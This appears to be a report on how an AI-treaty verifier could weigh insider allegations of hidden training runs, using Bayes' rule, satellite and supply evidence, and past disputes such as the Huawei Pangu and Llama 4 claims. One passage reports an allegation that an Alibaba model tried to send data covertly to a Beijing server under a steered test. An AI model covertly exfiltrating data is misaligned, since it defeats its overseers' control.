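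A state that wanted to avoid thermal cameras could put the chips under the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that heat from a working site would probably be undetectable except in shallow, calm water. Construction would be harder to hide, because the hull requires skills similar to those needed for full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can build, and perhaps only 20 to 30 ships can lay the power cables. Repairs would also be very difficult. Teague and colleagues therefore think a state would be more likely to use an underground or disguised building on land, such as the warehouse.

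### Buildings, chips, people and logs

The combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation distinguishes data centres from warehouses and factories, according to Epoch AI. Free satellite images go back years, so staff could check when each appeared at the warehouse. A substation that had stood there for a decade because the building was once a foundry would add little support to the allegation. Local permits may list the generators, but many governments do not publish permits. Epoch AI's own database cannot replace a search, because in December 2026 it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%, and mostly listed American sites.

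Sales records are also incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving around a million untraced. The alleged 20,000 chips would be 2% of that million, so a missing purchase record would barely count against the informant.

Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors check samples of sales data while national authorities hold the full records. If the company received its chips in ten shipments and inspectors checked 5% of all shipments at random, they would have a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. Inspectors would do better to ask chiller and transformer suppliers about large orders in the region, though a request to the informant's own employer could expose him.

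Finding the chips would not confirm that they were used to train a forbidden model, because the owner might have smuggled them past export controls and be renting them out. Under the draft treaty, any undeclared cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s would itself be serious, but staff should keep that finding separate from the training claim.

Large training runs need people nearby. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per GPU, the alleged site would have nine or ten interruptions a day. Software can restart many jobs, but someone has to replace failed parts and clean fibre connections, so the site should have skilled technicians at all hours and regular deliveries of network parts. Deliveries of optical transceivers would be stronger evidence than night shifts, because a cold store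 also has night shifts but doesn't need transceivers.

Researchers' movements are weaker evidence. An engineer who stops publishing and moves to a small town may have joined a secret project, changed careers or had a child. To find out, the verifier would need intrusive surveillance that would also cover many innocent people.

An undeclared site has no declared logs, but the company's other sites do. Scher points out that ideas that work in small experiments often fail at larger scale, so the company's engineers probably tested their methods at those sites first. Staff could look there for missing job numbers, unexplained idle weeks and missing chips. The itemised hardware lists that Krawec proposes would help them find missing chips, particularly if the lists included serial numbers. But a company can falsify both logs and lists. Baker and colleagues would also compare declared work with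 readings from power meters and other sensors, but the technology is not ready.

### Independent evidence and circular reporting

Two pieces of evidence are independent if the lie or mistake behind one would not also produce the other. Suppose a newspaper run by exiles reports on the same warehouse in May, and a week later a foreign government passes on a similar tip from "a reliable source". The verifier now has three reports, counting the chiller technician's, but the technician may have spoken to the newspaper, and the government's analyst may have read the article. This would be circular reporting, in which several reports seem independent but come from one source. Much of the support for Curveball's story was similarly weak.

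Staff can check the technician's intake record for anyone else he has told. If the government refuses to say where its own source got the story, staff should assume that its tip may be a repeat of his. Shared errors are especially useful for detecting a common source, because two honest witnesses would both know that the building has a blue roof but would be unlikely to misspell the site manager's name in the same way.

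Two pieces of physical evidence can also have a common cause. A bitcoin mine would produce both a hot roof and a large electricity bill, so a verifier that found both would learn little more than from either one alone. Delivery records for AI servers would corroborate a heat image of the roof better than the bill would, because a mine would have no reason to buy such servers.

Researchers' own methods may also make estimates agree. Epoch AI has six estimates, some from its own models, of the power capacity of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. It reports that its cooling model usually comes within about 20% of other estimates, but it had adjusted the model using those same estimates. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement at sites not used for the adjustment would be.

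### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule shows how much a new piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the number of true cases with the number of false ones. If 5 reports in 100 are true, the odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the allegation is true, divided by its probability if the allegation is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability of the allegation unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

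Suppose 60% of true informants can give an account as detailed as the technician's, but only 12% of false ones can. The ratio is 60 ÷ 12 = 5, so the odds rise from 1:19 to 5:19. To turn odds into a probability, staff divide the first number by the sum of both, which gives 5 ÷ 24, or about 21%.

The verifier then orders a thermal image. Suppose the building would look hot in 90% of cases where the allegation is true and 15% of cases where it is false. A hot image then has a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 15 = 6, and a cold one has a ratio of 10 ÷ 85, or about 0.12.

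| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1:19 | 5% |
| The technician's account | 5:19 | 21% |
| His account and an independent one of equal strength | 25:19 | 57% |
| His account and another from the same origin | 5:19 | 21% |
| His account and a hot image | 30:19 | 61% |
| His account and a cold image | 0.59:19 | 3% |

Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 10,000 reports, 500 would be true and 9,500 false. Informants would give a detailed account in 300 of the true reports and 1,140 of the false ones. The building would look hot in 270 of those 300 true cases and 171 of those 1,140 false ones, so 270 of the 441 hot buildings, or 61%, would contain a real violation.

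The repeated account adds no evidence because it would exist whether or not the original was true. Staff who mistook it for an independent account would wrongly raise the probability from 21% to 57%.

Staff can make a similar error with related physical evidence. Suppose electricity records also suggest a 30 MW load, and staff give them a likelihood ratio of 6 too. They would calculate odds of 180:19, or a probability of 90%. But nearly any building that hot must use a lot of power. If such records exist for 100% of the hot buildings in true cases and 90% of those in false cases, the ratio is only about 1.1 and the probability rises to about 64%.

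### How much the inputs matter

These inputs are all illustrative, because nobody knows what share of reports to an AI verifier would be true, how often a false informant could give a detailed account, or how many wrongly accused buildings would look hot. The share of true reports makes a particularly large difference.

| Share of reports that are true | After the account | After a hot image too | After a cold image instead |
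|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 23% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 21% | 61% | 3% |
| 20% | 56% | 88% | 13% |

Concealment most weakens the evidence from a cold thermal image. If the operator can hide the heat in half of all real violations, a hot image raises the probability of a violation from 21% to only 47%, and a cold one lowers it to 13% instead of 3%. An image taken after the run has finished would be even weaker evidence.

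The calculation is useful even with rough inputs, because staff have to estimate how often an innocent site would look the same. Two assessors who disagree about the warehouse can find out whether they disagree about the informant or about bitcoin mines. They can settle the second point by photographing a sample of ordinary industrial buildings. Staff should write down their estimates before the image arrives, with a range where they are unsure, because afterwards they may be tempted to decide that a cold roof was to be expected.

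### Evidence the accuser chose

Evidence that the accuser chose to supply deserves a lower likelihood ratio than the same evidence found by the verifier, because the accuser may have left out whatever pointed the other way. Even an honest technician might photograph the server racks but not the freezers next door that suggest an innocent explanation. A dishonest accuser can look for a suspicious building first and then invent a story about it.

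Suppose a third of false accusers search for a hot building first and always find one, while 15% of the others happen to name one. About 43% of falsely accused buildings would then look hot. The likelihood ratio of a hot image falls from 6 to about 2.1, and the probability that the technician's claim is true rises to only 35% instead of 61%. This holds even if the verifier orders the image itself, since the accuser chose where it would look. Staff should therefore favour checks that the accuser could not have made beforehand, such as comparing the claim with confidential delivery records.

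Selection can also affect technical tests. In October 2026 the Canadian AI developer Cohere, a potential rival of Alibaba, reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next model had tried to send a short test string to a server in Beijing. Cohere had given the model the start of a network command and let it fill in the address, and some of the addresses belonged to Alibaba. The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* reports that critics objected that this steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it occurred unprompted. They thought Alibaba's training exercises had probably taught the model to store files on the company's servers. Cohere then published the raw records of its evaluations. A verifier should ask any accuser for the full set of trials, including those in which nothing happened.

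### The Huawei employee and the Pangu model

Anonymous people claiming to be insiders have already accused AI developers of dishonesty. Two prominent cases from 2025 concerned how a company had trained its model, which a verifier might also have to establish, though neither involved a treaty or a hidden data centre.

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters. On 4 July an entity calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub that accused Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's smaller Qwen-2.5 14B. According to zhangxinyue (2025) on the Chinese news site TMTPost, the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

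*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) measures how the values of a model's attention parameters, which it uses to relate words to one another, vary from layer to layer. For most pairs of models, these patterns had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, but for Pangu and Qwen the correlation was 0.927. Models that developers had openly adapted from Qwen kept almost the same pattern. Another Qwen model, which Alibaba had expanded from a smaller one much as Huawei allegedly did, also strongly resembled the smaller one.

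Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation on 5 July, saying that Pangu Pro MoE was trained on Huawei's own Ascend chips and was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). HonestAGI had also found a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code. Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab said it had referenced open-source code under the relevant standards. A company that reused Alibaba's code but trained its own weights would leave the same notice, so the notice has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is little evidence that Pangu's weights came from Qwen.

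A self-described Huawei employee then posted a long account on GitHub, which the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025) summarises from Chinese. The poster alleged that a team called the Small Model Lab had repeatedly taken competitors' weights, first from Qwen 2.5 and then from DeepSeek-V3, and passed them off as its own work. Colleagues had reportedly said the team trained on "dirty data" to remove traces of Qwen. The poster praised another Huawei team that had struggled to train large models from scratch.

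The account seems to confirm the paper, but it appeared after the paper was public, so its claim about Qwen could just repeat the paper's finding. The claim about DeepSeek is more useful because it goes beyond that finding and implies that the larger Pangu model would match DeepSeek-V3 on a similar test. The claim about dirty data is hearsay. The poster's admiration for the other team might explain how they knew about the alleged copying, or it might be a motive to exaggerate it.

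The strength of the paper's evidence depends on how often unrelated models match that closely by chance. HonestAGI compared 12 models, which make 66 pairs. Even if no other pair reached 0.9, the true rate of chance matches could be nearly 5%, and higher if the author had tried several measures and reported the most striking. Because Huawei published the weights, anyone could repeat the calculation, but that would only confirm the number. To interpret it, an independent laboratory would need to test many more models with known histories, including unrelated ones with similar designs.

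HonestAGI later deleted its analysis from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy. It might have removed the paper because of errors or because of pressure. Huawei and its accusers never agreed on a neutral examiner, and the employee's identity was never publicly confirmed. Huawei could have offered outside experts versions of the model saved early in training, which should look quite different if the model was trained from scratch than if it began as Qwen.

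### The forum post about Llama 4

Meta released its first Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. Within days, someone who claimed to have worked on them wrote on a Chinese-language forum that managers had suggested mixing questions from public tests into the training data to improve disappointing scores. The poster claimed to have resigned in protest and to have asked Meta to leave their name off the technical report, and also claimed that Meta's vice-president of AI had resigned for the same reason. Joelle Pineau, who held a similar title, had announced her departure days earlier, so an outsider could have added that detail. She also led a different group from the one that built Llama 4.

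Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI group, denied on X that the company had trained on test questions. He blamed uneven performance on cloud services that were still adjusting their software. Licheng Yu, a Meta researcher, denied the allegation under his own name and challenged the poster to identify a single test question in the training data, which nobody is known to have done.

A separate finding made the accusation seem more credible. Meta had advertised its model's second-place ranking on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The ranked version was an experimental one tuned for conversation, which Meta had not released. When LMArena tested the public version, it came 32nd. Meta had disclosed that the ranked version was experimental, but LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. In January 2026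 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different tests to get better results.

The ranking supports a claim that Meta presented its scores misleadingly, which is different from the poster's claim that managers wanted to train on the tests. A company willing to do one might be more willing to do the other, so the ranking has a likelihood ratio somewhat above 1 for the poster's claim. LeCun had not led the Llama 4 team, and his remark did not confirm that anyone had trained on test questions.

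A more direct test would be to give the model new questions of the same type and difficulty. A model that had memorised the old ones should do noticeably worse on the new ones. But developers train on text from billions of web pages, some of which contain test questions, so a drop could mean only that the old questions were included by accident. To show that managers had ordered their inclusion, an investigator would need the training data, the records of who added the questions and the messages about why. Outsiders had none of these, and the poster's identity and central claim remain unconfirmed.

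## Why and how a rival state would plant an allegation

Nobody has shown that a government was behind the anonymous posts about Huawei and Meta. But a government could easily write such a post, and a treaty would give it more reason to, because a verifier, unlike a web forum, can send inspectors into a rival's data centre.

### What a state could gain

The aims below are inferences from the draft proposals and from older arms-control disputes.

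| Aim | How a planted report could serve it | Who has to believe the report |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a rival's secrets | Inspectors enter a site and the accuser finds out what they saw | The verifier, enough to inspect |
| Delay a rival | The site preserves records, answers questions or stops work | The verifier, enough to open an inquiry |
| Use up inspections | Inspectors visit innocent sites | The verifier, several times |
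| Bury true reports | Staff receive more reports than they can examine | Nobody |
| Excuse its own violation | Each side now accuses the other | Part of the public |
| Discredit the treaty or prepare to leave it | The dispute drags on without an answer | Supporters at home |

A state that wants to learn how a rival connects tens of thousands of chips could invent an engineer who reports a secret training run at the rival's data center. Even if the inspectors find no violation, the accusing state could learn about the design by reading their findings or having an officer on the team. Delaying the rival's work is easier, particularly if the verifier can demand a shutdown during an inquiry, as Baker and colleagues propose for extreme cases. Pausing a permitted ten-week run for three weeks would make it take 30% longer.

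Scher and colleagues propose a yearly limit of 20 short-notice inspections per party. This would give a violator a reason to use up the limit by planting false reports about its own innocent sites. If inspectors used 15 visits on warehouses that held only frozen food, they would have five left for the building that held chips. The violator could also cite the 15 clean results when it objected to the next visit.

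### When planting pays

If the verifier traces a false report to its origin, the state behind it may lose an agent and find that nobody believes its later reports, including the true ones. The rival may retaliate with allegations of its own. An inspection can also backfire by clearing the rival in public. Planting pays when:

chance that it works × gain > chance of exposure × cost of exposure + cost of preparation

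Suppose a state values a look inside a rival's hall at 100 and thinks an allegation from an invented engineer has a 30% chance of getting it one. It expects a 10% chance of exposure, which would lose it 200, and it spends 5 on preparation. The expected gain is 30 and the expected loss, including preparation, is 25, so the state plants the allegation. If the verifier could raise the chance of exposure to 15%, the expected loss would be 35 and the state would do better not to plant it.

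Exposure does less harm to a state at war or under sanctions, because it has less goodwill to lose. A state that only wants to cause confusion has a much better chance of success, since it doesn't need anyone to act on the report. Either kind of state may find it worthwhile to plant an allegation even if the verifier is good at catching planted ones.

A government can also make a false accusation openly, which identifies it as the source but means it doesn't have to run an agent. Most of the cases below are open accusations, perhaps because secret ones are rare or because those that worked were never discovered.

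### Germ-warfare accusations in the Korean War

On 22 February 1952, North Korea's foreign minister told the United Nations that American aircraft had dropped insects carrying plague, cholera and other diseases. China published the same charge that day, and on 8 March it claimed that the United States had sent 448 aircraft over its northeast in under a week. *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* (Leitenberg, 2016) reconstructs the campaign from Soviet and Chinese documents. The allegations took up a quarter of Soviet media coverage between mid-March and mid-April, and millions of people joined protest marches.

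China and North Korea turned down repeated offers from the World Health Organization and the Red Cross to investigate. They instead invited two groups organised by Soviet-controlled bodies, neither of which did its own fieldwork. The larger group was chaired by the British scientist Joseph Needham, and its only bacteriologist was also a KGB general. It wrote a 669-page report based on evidence that its hosts supplied.

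Outside scientists soon noticed that some of the alleged diseases don't occur naturally in the insects said to carry them, and that the insects would have frozen within moments. According to Leitenberg, American records show that the only biological weapon the United States had during the war was a fungus that attacks wheat, which neither China nor North Korea ever accused it of using.

The best evidence of fabrication came from the accusing side. In January 1998 researchers obtained copies of 12 Soviet documents. In one, dated 2 May 1953, the Soviet leadership told Mao Zedong that the accusations had been "fictitious". Wu Zhili, who had run the health service of the Chinese forces in Korea, wrote a memoir in 1997 that a Chinese journal published in 2013, after his death. He recalled that soldiers found insects in the snow in January 1952, but that his laboratory isolated no dangerous bacteria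 from them and he found nobody who had fallen ill. When he reported this, his commander called him an American agent. He kept his job and helped to prepare the evidence, and one of his assistants spent five days fetching two tubes of plague bacteria from a Chinese city. Wu wrote his memoir before the researchers obtained the Soviet documents, so it corroborates them independently.

Some people still dispute this conclusion. Qu Aiguo, a Chinese military historian, objected that the Soviet documents were copies and came out of a power struggle after Stalin's death. Leitenberg accepts both points but denies that they make the documents unreliable. A Russian archive has since published other messages on the subject between Mao, Stalin and Zhou Enlai. An essay titled *On the Biological Warfare “Hoax” Thesis* calls Leitenberg's case a house of cards built on forged documents, but forgery of the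 Soviet papers would not by itself explain Wu's memoir. China and North Korea have never withdrawn the charge. According to the Wilson Center, the Chinese government later closed the journal that printed Wu's memoir.

It remains unclear who started the fabrication. Mao's cable to Stalin of 21 February 1952 presents the attacks as real, and Stalin's reply does the same. One may have deceived the other, or both may have knowingly repeated the false claim in writing.

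For a treaty verifier, the most worrying evidence is the confessions of captured American airmen, who said they had dropped germ weapons. They were real airmen who had flown over Korea, so they would have passed any check of identity and access. An interviewer could have exposed the coercion only by speaking to them somewhere their captors had no power over them. Wu wrote sarcastically that he admired the "persuasion work" in the prison camps.

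The plan also depended on many people keeping quiet. One Chinese lieutenant refused to lie to Needham's group about where he had found fleas until his superiors persuaded him. North Korean peasants told doctors at a Hungarian field hospital that Chinese soldiers had put packets of insects in the snow. An interviewer who reached the lieutenant or the peasants in 1952 might have settled the question decades earlier.

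### Russia's claims about laboratories in Ukraine

Russia alleged that the United States was developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories, in breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, and used the treaty's own procedures to pursue the claim. CSIS, a Washington research organisation, describes a campaign that ran from October 2021 to December 2022 and served to justify the invasion of Ukraine. The story was easier to believe because the laboratories existed and the Pentagon funded work in them. The American government describes that work as disease surveillance and laboratory safety.

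The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. A member with a complaint can call a meeting of the members under Article V, and then ask the Security Council to investigate under Article VI. Russia did both in 2022. At the September meeting it presented an American patent, the germ collections held in Ukrainian laboratories, American funding for those laboratories, and a Turkish drone that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol. Each of these also has an innocent explanation, so none is strong evidence of a weapons programme.

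Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, went through the statements of the 90 states that attended, fewer than half of those entitled to.

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Alleged a violation | 1 (Russia) |
| Supported Russia's right to ask, without alleging a violation | 8 |
| Accused by Russia | 2 (the United States and Ukraine) |
| Rejected the allegations | 42 |
| Supported only the treaty or its procedures | 12 |
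| Made no public statement | 25 |

Russia then gave the Security Council a 310-page dossier containing the same material, and proposed a commission of all 15 Council members that would report within 28 days. On 2 November only China joined Russia in voting for it. France, Britain and the United States voted against, and ten states abstained. Lentzos concludes that 13 states found the allegations lacking in evidence, which probably overstates the result. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022) records that India and the United Arab Emirates gave mainly procedural reasons for abstaining. Ghana wanted a "compelling prima facie case" before any investigation. Norway objected that the accuser had drafted the terms of the inquiry.

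Other states found Russia's evidence weak, and UN officials repeatedly told the Council that they knew of no such programme. But no neutral team inspected the laboratories, and the UN said it had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to do so. China could therefore argue when it voted that Russia's questions remained unanswered, although the United States and Ukraine had replied in detail in September. The only earlier meeting under Article V was also inconclusive. It was held in 1997, after Cuba accused the United States of spreading insects to damage its crops.

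Losing the vote seems to have done Russia little harm. At the treaty's review conference a few weeks later, Russia showed a short film of its evidence, including pesticide drones in a car park and cardboard boxes with American aid stickers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need Biological Verification and Attribution Tools to Combat Disinformation*, Russian delegates hinted that they might block agreement at the conference, where every decision needed consensus. Lentzos points out that nothing stops Russia from making the same complaint again. CSIS admits it is hard to measure how much such campaigns change policy, so the benefit to Russia is also uncertain.

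### The "dirty bomb" claim of October 2022

In the same weeks, Russia also accused Ukraine of preparing a dirty bomb, an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material, and inspectors were able to test this accusation. President Putin publicly urged the IAEA on 27 October to inspect Ukrainian sites, according to Interfax's *IAEA inspection finds no sign of unregistered nuclear activity*.

Ukraine had asked for the inspections in writing. Within days, inspectors visited the three places Russia had named: a research institute in Kyiv, a uranium processing plant and a rocket factory in Dnipro. The IAEA (2022) reported that they had unfettered access and found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity or material. They also took environmental samples, which can reveal traces of past work. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *IAEA does not find evidence of ‘dirty bombs’ in Ukraine* (2022) reports that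 the agency's members adopted a resolution welcoming the finding on 17 November.

While people were still paying attention, the visits tested Russia's claim about the places it had named, though they could not show that Ukraine had no such project anywhere. Ukraine could accept the visits because the IAEA's inspectors already worked under agreed rules for what they could see and sample. An AI laboratory might hesitate longer, since a rival could learn much more from its server halls.

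Putin's call for inspections also shows that an accuser who demands a check may be insincere. He may have expected Ukraine to refuse, or to look bad whatever it did. Rejecting every neutral investigator, as China and North Korea did in 1952, is a much stronger sign that the claim is false.

### The dispute over Douma

Over Douma, each side accused the other of inventing evidence. On 7 April 2018, during a Syrian government offensive, people in the rebel-held town died after a reported gas attack. Russia and Syria denied that the government was responsible, and some of their supporters claimed that rebels had staged the scene. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week later. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the treaty banning chemical weapons, took until March 2019 to publish its first full findings.

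A second team then investigated who was responsible. The OPCW (2023) concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders, and that chlorine from one of them killed 43 named people. The team reviewed over 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data from 70 samples, and commissioned trials in which experts dropped cylinders. It looked into the scenarios that Syria and other states had suggested and found no concrete information to support them. "Reasonable grounds" is the usual standard of proof for international fact-finding, but it is lower than a criminal court's. Syria refused to let the team visit the sites.

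Critics still reject the finding. In October 2019 WikiLeaks published documents from two people who presented themselves as whistleblowers and disputed the OPCW's first report. According to CSIS, an independent inquiry found that they had misrepresented their connection to the investigation and deliberately breached confidentiality. This counts against their authority but doesn't show whether their technical arguments were right. ScheerPost's *OPCW confirms it buried critical evidence in Syria chemical weapons probe* (2026) argues that the second team asked its toxicologist to assess only selected witness accounts, and that it never addressed a German assessment that the froth seen on victims did not fit chlorine exposure.

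The objection matters because it concerns the cause of death. But it doesn't address most of the evidence about the cylinders and their flight, which anyone who believes that rebels staged the attack also has to explain. The available record supports, at most, the conclusion that the OPCW's finding is well founded and that a minority still contests the medical part of it.

Douma also produced the closest known example of a state sending controlled witnesses to a treaty verifier. In December 2024, weeks after Bashar al-Assad's government fell, two doctors and a nurse said it had forced them to lie to OPCW investigators. AFP's *Syrian medics say were coerced into false chemical attack testimony* (2024) reports that officials told them on 14 April 2018 that investigators would interview them at a Damascus hotel, and ordered them to record the conversations on a hidden device or a phone. By 2024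 the medics had a reason to distance themselves from the old government, so their account also needs some caution. If it is accurate, the investigators interviewed real medical staff who had been in Douma, and only their story was false. A verifier could have taken away the witnesses' phones and met them outside Syria, and it should have given little weight to anything they said while the government could still punish them.

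### Lavizan-3 and Natanz

The National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exile opposition group, has made both a sound accusation and one that was almost certainly wrong. On 24 February 2015 it announced that Iran had been secretly enriching uranium since 2008 in a hall deep under the suburbs of Tehran, at a site it called Lavizan-3. The group claimed that the hall held advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium (The Washington Times, 2015). It had satellite pictures and a photograph of a heavy door, which it said was lined with lead to stop radiation.

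Baxter (2015), in *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story*, compared the claim with satellite images going back more than ten years. He found no electrical substation, high-voltage lines, or vehicles on the grounds, and the soil had looked undisturbed since 2004. Snow lay evenly above the supposed hall, although warm air from its ventilation should have melted some of it. The door did not support the claim either, because a few sheets of paper can stop the alpha particles that uranium gives off. Jeffrey Lewis, the researcher who published the analysis, had also found someone who had recently visited the building. The visitor described a plant for making identity documents, which is what Iran said it was.

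This is strong evidence against there being a large enrichment plant, but weaker evidence against a small laboratory, which would need less power and fewer deliveries, as Baxter partly acknowledges. The visitor was one unnamed person, and neither his account nor the satellite images can replace an IAEA inspection. However, Secretary of State John Kerry told Congress that the United States was "well aware" of the facility and had it on a list, according to The Washington Times (2015), though he did not say what kind of list. The NCRI stood by its claim and demanded immediate access for inspectors, in a statement that a blog reposted as *Iran regime's hysteric reaction to NCRI* (2015). Within days the map site Wikimapia had relabelled the building with the group's description, and a careless analyst could have mistaken the label for a second source.

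The NCRI had been right before. In August 2002 it disclosed a secret uranium enrichment site at Natanz that proved to be real. It is less clear whether the group discovered the site itself. *Is the Iranian Government Hiding a Nuclear Weapon Site* (2025), published by the partisan American website PJ Media, claims that US intelligence had already discovered Natanz in the late 1990s. Even if that is true, the disclosure was accurate, and an analyst who dismissed it because the group wanted to overthrow Iran's government would have missed one of the most important nuclear sites in the world.

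By 2015 an assessor could reasonably have given the NCRI a middling grade as a source, but would still have needed to know who took the photograph of the door, and where.

In May 2025, shortly before talks between Iran and the United States, the group alleged another hidden weapons site. Iran International's *Iran calls report on alleged secret nuclear weapons site politically motivated* (2025) quotes Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, as saying that such pictures appear "like clockwork" when talks are about to resume. An accuser who wanted to wreck the talks would choose that moment, but so would an honest one who wanted the negotiators to know about the site. The timing is therefore little evidence either way.

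### Accusations traded over a missile treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of breaking it. Russia replied that American violations were far more numerous, and pointed to a missile-defence system in Romania. It also denied that the missile in question existed. In 2017, after the Americans published information about the missile, Russia admitted having it but said its range was within the rules.

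CSIS treats the counter-accusation as a way to deflect attention from Russia's own violation, and the sequence of denials supports that reading. NATO found that Russia was in breach and that the United States was not. As an American-led alliance, NATO had an interest in the verdict, but its finding against Russia is more persuasive because Russia first denied having the missile and then admitted it.

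The American accusation was also convenient for Washington, since it gave the United States grounds to leave a treaty that bound it. Russian officials said that the United States had wanted to remove legal obstacles to new weapons, and it did withdraw in August 2019. The accusation could still be true even if that was the motive. An accuser's interest is a reason to ask for better evidence, but American officials gave no concrete public explanation of the violation until November 2018, partly to protect their intelligence sources. Until then, Russia could claim that the lack of proof cleared it.

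A state with a secret training run could use the same method. If an insider exposes the run, the state could produce its own "insider" from a rival laboratory within a week. The verifier should open a separate file for the second allegation and keep working on the first, because a violation by one party is not evidence that the other has complied.

### Burying true reports under false ones

A state that expects someone to expose it could also hide the true report among hundreds of false ones. Suppose a verifier receives 100 reports a year, of which 5 are true. If a hostile state adds 400 fakes of the same quality as the other false reports, the share of true reports falls from 5% to 1%.

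| | Before the flood | After the flood |
|---|---|---|
| True reports with a detailed account | 3 | 3 |
| Other false reports with a detailed account | about 11 | about 11 |
| Planted fakes with a detailed account | 0 | 48 |
| Chance that a detailed account is true | 21% | 5% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer, because a likelihood ratio of 5 turns odds of 1 to 99 into 5 to 99, or a probability of about 5%. The informant's account is as detailed as before, but the flood of fakes gives the verifier much less reason to believe it. A verifier that acts on any report with more than a 10% chance of being true would have acted on this one before the flood but would now dismiss it. If AI tools let 60% of the fakes pass as detailed accounts, the chance that the informant's account is true falls to about 1%.

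The verifier can recover much of what it has lost by checking more reports against outside evidence. Before the flood, staff would have ordered thermal images of about 14 buildings. Now they would need about 62. At the rates in the warehouse example, the images would still identify nearly all of the three true cases, along with about nine innocent hot buildings. A verifier with the budget for 62 images could handle this flood. One that relied on interviews would struggle, because the 400 fakes, at four hours each, would take 1,600 hours, or 40 weeks of one person's work.

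Staff should also estimate the share of true reports separately for each kind of report. Suppose that 20 of the original 100 reports came from people whose names and jobs staff had confirmed, and that 3 of these were true. If all 400 fakes arrive anonymously through the web form, the share among confirmed employees stays at 15%, while the share among anonymous reports falls from 2.5% (2 in 80) to 0.4% (2 in 480). To dilute the reports from confirmed employees, the state would have to recruit hundreds of real employees, which would be expensive and hard to keep secret.

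A flood of false reports therefore most hurts honest informants who are too frightened to give their names. A lawyer's confirmation of their jobs would distinguish some of them from the other anonymous informants. The verifier should also keep a monthly count of anonymous reports. If the number jumps from eight to 200 in April, staff can assume that a lower share of April's reports are honest without discounting the account of a technician who wrote in February.

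## Deciding whether to inspect and limiting abusive requests

After checking a report, the verifier has to decide whether it justifies a visit. The most intrusive option is a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request. Staff can take several milder steps first, and the warehouse alleged to hold 20,000 chips is a useful example for working out which ones.

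### Steps before a challenge inspection

| Step | What staff would do about the warehouse | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Remote checks | Order a thermal image and look for matching delivery records | Nothing from a satellite image, something if a supplier talks |
| Interviews | Ask engineers at the company's declared sites about missing chips | Little, if staff ask everyone the same questions |
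| Request for clarification | Ask the government what the building is for | Which building staff suspect |
| Visit by invitation | See the rooms that the host agrees to show | Which building staff suspect, with time to prepare |
| Challenge inspection | Enter at short notice with a right of access | Which building staff suspect, with hours to prepare |

Staff should finish the checks that give no warning before asking the government anything, because an operator who knows which building is under suspicion can start moving chips.

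Existing treaties set deadlines for clarification. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (*Article IX*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), a state can question another state through the executive council, a committee of member states. The council has 24 hours to forward the question, the accused state has 10 days to answer, and the council has another 24 hours to pass the answer on. If the answer is inadequate, the council can have experts examine the evidence and hold a special session. One exchange could take 12 days, about a sixth of the alleged ten-week run.

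The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, reprinted in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), cuts the time for an answer to 48 hours. States have had little practice with this step. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) notes that this step has received far less attention than the treaty's on-site inspections, which the treaty's organisation has rehearsed.

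Even a false answer can be useful. If the government replies that the warehouse stores frozen food, it can't easily claim a month later that the heat comes from a bitcoin mine. Staff should therefore ask an open question and withhold the thermal image until they have the answer, as interviewers do with evidence against a suspect.

Inspectors who visit by invitation depend on what the host wants to show them. Ukraine's invitation in 2022 let the IAEA check all three sites that Russia had named. North Korea had also invited the agency 30 years earlier, but misled it about one building.

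### When an inspection is worth its cost

The rule for acting on a report applies to inspections too. If *p* is the probability of a violation, *C* the cost of a needless inspection, including the secrets it exposes and the ill will it causes, and *L* the loss from missing a violation, the verifier should inspect when:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

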